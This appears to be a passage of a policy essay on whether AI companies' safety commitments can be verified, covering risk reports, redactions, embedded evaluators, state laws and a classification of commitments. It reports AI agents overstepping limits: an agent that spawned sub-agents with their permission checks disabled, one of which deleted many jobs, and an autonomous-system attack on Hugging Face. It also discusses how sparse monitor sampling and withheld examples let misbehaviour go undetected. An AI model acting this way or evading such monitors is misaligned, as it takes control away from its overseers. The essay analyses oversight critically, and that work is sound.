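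Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, in which they list what they did about each part of it and state whether they changed anything because of it. Listing the actions would take little effort and would resolve many of the zeros. Determining whether the commitment caused any changes is much harder, for the same reasons that effectiveness is hard to measure in general.

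### What Anthropic promises to disclose

Anthropic's current policy has more detailed rules about evidence than the White House commitments did. Its risk reports must cover every model it has released. They must also cover internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. If it finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The rules on internal models fill a gap, because a company can use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model's added risk is significant enough for those rules to apply.

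Anthropic may redact material for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to justify each one briefly. Readers will therefore know that material is missing, but not always what kind.

A full external review is meant to deal with this problem. The reviewer receives the report with only the cuts that Anthropic needs to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights, and comments publicly on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. One question for the reviewer is whether anything hidden from the public matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. This is the right question because readers mainly need to know about cuts that would change the conclusion.

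Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The outside reviewer gets it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. Most reviews will therefore arrive after the executives have decided what to do. These reviews can still correct the public record but may come too late to influence the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

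Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". This is the policy's most direct check on compliance. A reviewer could confirm that the company published its reports on time, briefed the Trust and shared the full report with at least 200 employees. The review will not cover substantive outcomes, so a company that followed every procedure but reached a bad conclusion about risk could pass. The clause does not specify which commitments are the main ones, and it does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

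Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its policy. Anthropic must investigate and document each report, and it updates the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public. The public might therefore never learn that the best evidence of a breach exists. To count confirmed breaches, an outsider would need access to the investigation files or the quarterly updates.

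### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model from their own offices on terms that the company set. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

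A company's power to veto the publication of reviews weakens the evidence even if the company never uses it, because readers of a published review cannot tell whether others were blocked. If five evaluators review a company's models and the company blocks the one critical report, the public sees four favorable reviews and does not know that there was a fifth.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his promise after details were disclosed about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

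Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor before anyone outside the company had tested either one. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which can't be checked by testing the model alone. Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right.

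Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

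A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares two of these arrangements with METR's work at Anthropic and with the two older kinds of review.

| Review | What the reviewer can see | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information |
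| METR on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | Some sensitive information, but not the conclusions |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed |
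| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

The other two OpenAI assessments have different aims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length, reports that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI gives it. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz, this seems a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is not much of a public check on OpenAI.

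Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

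The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious limit, because some of the promised safeguards, such as those in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, apply to internal use. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model often deceived OpenAI's staff, it could tell the committee but not the public. The public might learn of the problem only if OpenAI released the model, after the internal use that the safeguards are meant to cover.

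Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor often misses a certain kind of attack, for example, Apollo Research would need to find the missed attacks in the records or persuade OpenAI to confirm the remark. The rule protects OpenAI from having a careless comment reported as fact. But it also makes the least documented problems the hardest to publish, and interviews are one of the few ways to find those problems.

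Critics told NPR that this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might deter employees from raising complaints about management.

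OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but they don't support the original claim about access, because Transluce describes its arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

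OpenAI also presents the program as a way of meeting the pledge it signed at the White House in September, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. That pledge required an outside auditor or evaluator but did not specify how much access it would have, so OpenAI could meet it with a program that provides less access than Altman promised.

One of the pilots' better features is that assessors can tell the public what they were unable to do. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo Research can explain how redactions affected its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures let readers tell whether an assessor looked and found nothing or was unable to look,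 though readers still don't see the missing evidence.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles for outside assessors, one of which is that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company broke a promise, because the public has an interest in knowing that before the company has fixed the problem.

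How close these arrangements come to a real audit depends on what an audit should be able to rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week pilot belongs near the bottom of such a scale. METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to continuous checking, but an evaluator who depends on the company's equipment and tools would struggle to detect a determined attempt to hide something.

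### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published several reviews based on evidence that the public can't see, and these reviews show the value of the extra access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August risk report, under terms agreed before METR's staff started. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and its feedback did not change the conclusions.

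Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for an evaluator because a low risk that rests on weak models will not last as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

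The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the redacted report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring. The examples weakened one of the reasons for concluding that the risk was low, but they did not overturn that conclusion.

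This is a single case, and Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But the case shows why an assessor shouldn't assume that redactions remove only unimportant technical details.

METR had much more access for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The difference matters for if-then commitments, because a company that has promised to act at a threshold has to act even if the risk is still low.

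The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of giving an evaluator access that the public doesn't share. Anthropic let METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to say that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

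Anthropic's reason is serious. If the evidence shows how the company speeds up its research, publishing it could accelerate the race that people are worried about. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second evaluator might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material. Readers of the public report can't judge whether METR chose the best interpretation, so they have to rely on its judgment and independence.

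The simplest remedy would be for Anthropic to show the same evidence to another evaluator with no connection to METR. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence. If they disagreed, readers would at least know the question was open.

### How independent are the reviewers?

Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. The people doing the review and their managers also may not have family ties to, be in a romantic relationship with, or share a home with anyone at Anthropic. Under the policy, reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

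METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models. Transluce is not taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either, but OpenAI is covering the cost of computing. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which the evaluator needs a satisfied client to stay in business. However, an evaluator still needs the company's permission to continue, and without access it would lose much of what makes its work distinctive.

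Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants.

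Comparing METR to a bank supervisor seems misleading about authority, which matters most when the two sides disagree. A bank can't dismiss a supervisor it dislikes, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR can't order Anthropic to change anything.

The point about social ties is harder to assess. Few people know enough about frontier models to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might leave only evaluators whom the company could easily mislead. Gyges was also writing in September, before METR called part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold. METR therefore doesn't always defer to its friends, but these criticisms don't show that it would be equally willing to say that the risk was high, which would harm Anthropic far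 more.

An assessor could partly account for reviewers' ties to the company by recording them next to each reviewer's findings and giving more weight to findings that go against the reviewer's interests. Criticism from a friendly reviewer is strong evidence, but a favorable conclusion needs support from someone less close to the company.

### What the law adds

Laws can give outsiders access without a company's invitation. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. To protect trade secrets or security, a company may redact the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it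 can and keep the full text for five years.

The duty to keep records may be one of the law's most useful features for evaluators, because an official who investigates a dispute years later should be able to find out what a company cut from a document. However, the law doesn't require an independent audit, and a company's summary contains much less than METR can see inside Anthropic. For instance, an official might not be able to learn from a summary how widely OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.3-Codex.

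*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies verify their claims. If the state can't do much verifying, this approach rests on trust alone, and the report accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

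It also treats some basic questions as still open more than a year after the law passed. These include which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The question of detail matters most for evaluability, since a company's legal duty is vague if its framework is.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A dedicated office could help, because someone has to read the reports and know enough to ask for more information.

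The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, put it into practice, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each of their riskiest models. They have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

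A European official may therefore be able to evaluate a commitment that a member of the public can't. In California, the public gets the framework, while the state also receives summaries. Neither system gives ordinary readers the test results and internal records they would need to check a company's conclusions. But under both, officials can ask questions without worrying about losing access.

The law may not cover the promise a critic has in mind, either. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles the specific requirements of laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance documents. The legal duty to follow a published framework applies to the framework a company adopts to meet the law. If Anthropic missed a deadline that appears only in its voluntary policy, it would have broken a public commitment but not necessarily California law. An evaluator has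 to check which document contains a promise before asking who can enforce it or demand the evidence.

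## Which commitments could be verified in principle?

Once an evaluator has found the right document, they can sort each promise in it into one of four classes, based on what evidence would show a breach and who could see that evidence. Nobody appears to have published such a classification for AI companies before, and none of the companies has endorsed the one below.

### Four classes

Three questions, asked in order, are enough to place a clause.

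1. Could anything count as a breach, whatever the company said about its own beliefs, efforts or intentions? If not, the clause is not checkable as worded.
2. Would an ordinary reader who had all the facts recognize a breach? If not, because somebody has to judge technical quality, the clause is checkable only by expert judgment against a stated standard.
3. Could that reader get the facts without the company's permission? If so, the clause is checkable from the public record. If not, it is checkable with inside access, which an auditor, a regulator, a director or an employee might have.

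Experts often need inside access too, so an assessor should note separately what they would have to see.

The table applies these questions to fifteen clauses. Anthropic's clauses come from version 3.4 of its policy. The Google DeepMind and Meta clauses are worded as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quoted them in December 2025. xAI's clause is also from 2025.

| Class | Clause | Type of promise | What would show a breach, and to whom |
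|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Anthropic: publish a risk report every 3 to 6 months | Publication | Anyone could notice that six months had passed without one |
| Public record | Anthropic: publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, and log the changes | Publication | Anyone could compare two versions and find a change missing from the log |
| Inside access | Anthropic: disclose every redaction in a public risk report | Publication | Someone with the full report could find a cut that Anthropic had not disclosed |
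| Inside access | Anthropic: share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees | Process | Someone with the distribution list could count fewer than 200 names |
| Inside access | Anthropic: update the board every quarter on reports of noncompliance | Process | A director could notice a quarter without an update |
| Inside access | OpenAI, 2023: give 20% of its computing power to alignment research | Process | Someone with the computing records could add up what the research received |
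| Inside access | Anthropic: no non-disparagement terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public | Restraint | An employee could produce a contract with such a term |
| Inside access | Meta: stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated" | Restraint | Someone with Meta's records could see work continue after Meta had reached that finding |
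| Expert judgment | Anthropic: keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the current ones | Safeguard strength | Testers could find the new protections easier to get past than the old ones |
| Expert judgment | Anthropic: make a "strong argument" for safety, where its policy requires one | Safeguard strength | Specialists could find that the argument does not support its conclusion |
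| Expert judgment | Google DeepMind: apply its first weapons threshold to a model that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguard strength | Specialists could estimate the added harm and find that the company had missed it |
| Not checkable | Anthropic: delay development if it has a clear lead but no strong argument for safety | Restraint | Anthropic's own view of its lead both starts and ends the duty |
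| Not checkable | Anthropic: match the protections of safe competitors "as far as we can tell" | Safeguard strength | Anthropic would comply even if it misjudged them badly |
| Not checkable | Anthropic: "strive to avoid" lowering its goals simply because it can't achieve them | Motive | Anthropic could lower a goal and give another reason |
| Not checkable | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Restraint | Nothing, since xAI would comply whether or not it shut the system down |

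These clauses were chosen for variety, and most are Anthropic's because its policy contains many separate promises, so the number of clauses in each class doesn't measure how good the companies are.

### Publication and process

Promises to publish are the easiest to check. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, less than six months after the policy that introduced these reports took effect, so the next is due by 14 February 2027. Anthropic also promises that each report will describe its models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is exactly 30 days before publication, so Anthropic kept this promise.

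Outsiders can also easily check the changelog, but passing this check proves less. They can confirm that an entry exists and compare it with the policy text, but people may disagree about how much detail a log of "differences" should contain. The entry for version 3.0, the biggest change Anthropic has made to its policy, is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a separate announcement.

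Process promises are about what happens inside the company, so checking them requires records as well as access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident from the report in which an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but neither the company nor an auditor with full access to its systems could confirm this, because there is no monitoring record.

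Partial records cause a milder version of the same problem. One of Anthropic's monitors reads 0.2% of a broad category of internal tool-use traffic. If it samples calls at random, a misbehaving agent would have to make about 350 bad calls before the monitor had a 50% chance of reading one of them. An evaluator who found no bad calls in the monitor's findings would therefore learn little about rare events.

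### OpenAI's 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

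Outsiders couldn't work out how much computing power the pledge required, even though its number and period make it look like one of the most precise promises an AI company has made. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured but did not publish the total. It also didn't set a schedule. If the total in July 2023 was 100 units, OpenAI had to provide 20 by July 2027. At an even pace, the team should have had about 4 units by the time it was dissolved, but OpenAI could also have planned to provide 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the last.

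The share would also shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, it would grow from 100 units to 900 in two years, and the full 20 units would be about 2% of the total. Someone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would have expected far more.

If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI clearly wasn't honoring the spirit of the pledge. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the letter of it, because the four years were not over and the company could have said that other teams' safety research counted. An auditor with the computing records could settle this only after deciding what to count. The pledge therefore only barely belongs among the commitments that require inside access to verify.

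### Are the protections as strong as before?

Anthropic promises to keep its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons "equally or more robust" over time. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) writes that they will be at least as rigorous as those in place "today", meaning February 2026, but that it can't promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic could keep its promise about rigor even if attackers improve and the same protections stop fewer of them. A fair test would therefore give the same attackers the same time and tools against the old protections and the new ones.

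Another problem with the baseline is that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons were switched off for all traffic from the outside contractors who give Anthropic feedback on its models. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting also turned off logging of the classifiers' warnings, so nobody reviewed the traffic they would have flagged. The Next Web considers this the most serious issue in the August report.

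The gap existed in February 2026, when Anthropic promised protections as rigorous as "today's". Read literally, the promise would allow the same gap again. Anthropic surely did not mean that, since it didn't yet know about the gap, but an evaluator needs a list of the protections that were supposed to be working on that date, as well as the date itself.

Whether the gap broke Anthropic's policy is also debatable. Since version 2.0, the policy had allowed "sufficiently trusted users" to work under access controls and monitoring instead of the full protections. Anthropic could argue that the contractors were such users. A critic could reply that only the contractors' own agencies had vetted them, and that monitoring without a log of warnings hardly counts. The critic seems to have the better argument, but that conclusion depends on a judgment about what monitoring is adequate. Anthropic later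 searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding those from Anthropic's own testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. This is reassuring about harm but doesn't settle whether Anthropic complied with its policy.

Experts can also disagree about whether a "strong argument" for safety is strong enough, but their review is still a real check because they can reject the argument. For example, Anthropic argued in its first risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

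Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as good. He is right that nothing obliges Anthropic to accept METR's verdict. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that companies may have very different views of what good risk assessment is and that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, experts can check whether Anthropic meets the standard, but failing the check has no automatic consequence.

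### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's strongest promises to slow down are in an appendix about competitors, and all of them depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one.
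- If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection. Again, it will delay as needed.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. It will not necessarily delay.

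If Anthropic has a highly capable model and its safeguards fall short, its obligations depend on its competitors and on what it can find out about them.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close, and Anthropic has clear evidence of this | Yes |
| No competitor is close, but Anthropic can't tell | No |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards, and Anthropic has strong evidence of this | Yes, until it matches them |
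| One close competitor has weak safeguards | No |

Most of the evidence would have to come from companies that keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It promises its "best efforts" to assess competitors' protections once the second scenario applies, but it doesn't promise to investigate whether either scenario has begun. Without that promise, a company that would rather not delay has little reason to investigate.

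The second promise becomes less likely to apply as more companies catch up, because its condition must hold for "every" close competitor. If each competitor independently had a 70% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, the condition would hold 70% of the time with one competitor and 34% with three. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all three.

Under the first promise, Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Because a delay uses up the lead, a company that was six months ahead might wait about six months at most. It could stop sooner if it came to believe that a competitor was catching up, even if the competitor wasn't.

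To show that Anthropic broke the first promise, an evaluator would need evidence of what the company believed about its lead and evidence that it carried on without a strong argument. An internal memo with the words "we are clearly ahead" would be good evidence of that belief, but nothing requires anyone to write one. The clause is about what Anthropic believed, not its actual lead. METR is better placed than most to judge the actual lead because it has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality would presumably stop it from using one company's secrets to judge the other.

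Two Anthropic documents from November 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether even the first half of the trigger applies. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with US securities regulators. In the 10 November version, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain.

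Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of research. But the promises apply to highly capable models. If Anthropic crossed the threshold because of its expected pace, it is unclear which model, if any, became highly capable that day. The first promise also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its conditions may already be partly met. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

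Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who watched only those pages would have missed the decision. The evidence behind it is even harder to find. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July is disputed, and the margin is small. The August report put the acceleration shown by its leading indicators at less than a factor of 2. METR, which considers an earlier crossing plausible, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still lean toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date. Anthropic has also told investors that, at least once, it did not identify a significant acceleration until afterward.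 A promise that starts when Anthropic reaches a conclusion may therefore start late even if everyone involved is honest.

Anthropic hopes that commitments like these will help avoid an accidental race to the bottom. They can do so only if competitors can see whether Anthropic is keeping them. A company deciding whether to slow down gets little reassurance from a commitment if it can't tell whether the conditions that trigger it have been met.

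Another part of the policy partly remedies this. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must set out what it knows about those competitors in its risk report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The report would be a dated record of what Anthropic believed. If Anthropic had written that it was far ahead and then went ahead without a strong argument for safety, readers could see the contradiction.

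### Restraint and motive

Some promises of restraint are fairly easy to check. For example, Anthropic has promised not to silence its staff, and any employee with a contract can check whether it has kept that promise. Promises to stop building a model are harder to check because the company itself usually decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. If Meta never found that a model had reached its critical threshold, it could never break its promise to stop, however dangerous the model was.

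Companies can also change such a promise before its condition arises. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that pledge as a "binary trigger", which would have been simpler to check than the current appendix. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff replies to disappointed readers that the company could always revise the policy. This is a fair defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that a company's clean record on restraint may show only that it rewrote the promise before the condition arose.

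Promises about motive are the hardest to check. For example, Anthropic says it will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a public archive of old goals, provides several cases for testing this promise.

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
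| First phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements, then "broadly achieved" without much work on physical controls |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed "by July 8th" |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's Constitution, the public document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with less testing of its alignment arguments than Anthropic had intended |

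The first goal shows that precise goals can succeed. Anthropic compared its automated attacker with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this so far, but they know what the test was and could repeat it with access. For the policymaker goal, even the date is unclear, because readers can't tell from "by July 8th" whether Anthropic met a deadline of 1 July.

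The goal about the Constitution is a better test of motive. Anthropic explains that it had been checking a sample of its training data, that the checks found nothing its other reviews had missed, and that it is retiring the goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. That is a plausible reason for dropping the data checks, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic, by its own admission, fell short in testing the alignment arguments. An outsider can see that Anthropic fell short and then retired the goal 18 days after the target date, but not whether it retired the goal because it fell short. Internal messages might help, although people often have several reasons for a decision and write down the most respectable one. Anthropic promised only to "strive", so even a frank admission of that motive might not establish a breach.

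Anthropic promises to keep its old Roadmaps available, and anyone can check whether it does. People outside the company need this archive to tell whether Anthropic has quietly lowered a goal.

### Do companies find breaches only where the wording is precise?

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published a list of four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the requirements. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

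| Shortfall | How precise was the requirement? | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tests 3 days after the end of a 3-month interval | It had a number, though Anthropic called the definition of the interval ambiguous | Extended the interval to 6 months |
| Replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy | It named the tasks but was unclear about whether replacing them required an update | Removed the ambiguity |
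| Left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests | It depended on a judgment about good testing | Began to track such gaps |
| Did not design tests in one area to show a sixfold margin before the danger point | It had a number | Replaced the number with informal estimates |

Two of the four shortfalls involve a number, and a third involves named tasks. This fits the idea that companies mostly find breaches where their wording is precise, but four cases that Anthropic chose itself can't establish it. Vaguer promises are absent from the list, which could mean that Anthropic kept them or that nobody could tell whether it had.

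Such a list could mislead readers. Suppose a company breaks three precise promises, such as deadlines, and three vague ones, and its reviewers notice 90% of precise breaches but only 10% of vague ones. On average, the list will contain 2.7 precise breaches and 0.3 vague ones. Readers might conclude that the company often misses deadlines but keeps its vaguer promises, when it broke three of each.

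The gap in the biological classifiers is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic disclosed it even though it hadn't obviously missed any number in the policy. But the gap lasted eleven months, whereas anyone who checked the date could have noticed the late tests on the first day they were overdue. A company can still find a lapse in a vaguely worded commitment, but there is no date or figure to prompt anyone to look.

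Anthropic's responses also suggest a drawback to making precise commitments. After missing two numerical requirements, it relaxed one and dropped the other. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing tests makes them worse and its methods could not reliably measure a sixfold margin. Still, a company that publishes exact promises and admits to missing them gets criticism that a company with vague promises avoids. If readers treat small breaches as a sign of bad faith, companies will learn to write promises too vague for anyone to check.

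### Would two people sort the clauses in the same way?

A second coder would probably classify some clauses differently, and even a careful one might disagree on three of the harder ones. They might put Meta's promise to stop development under expert judgment, because somebody should check whether Meta's finding is correct. They might call OpenAI's compute pledge uncheckable, because OpenAI never said how to count compute. And they might think inside access would be enough to verify Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead, because a memo could reveal what the company believed.

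The usual way to measure agreement is to have two people code the clauses separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

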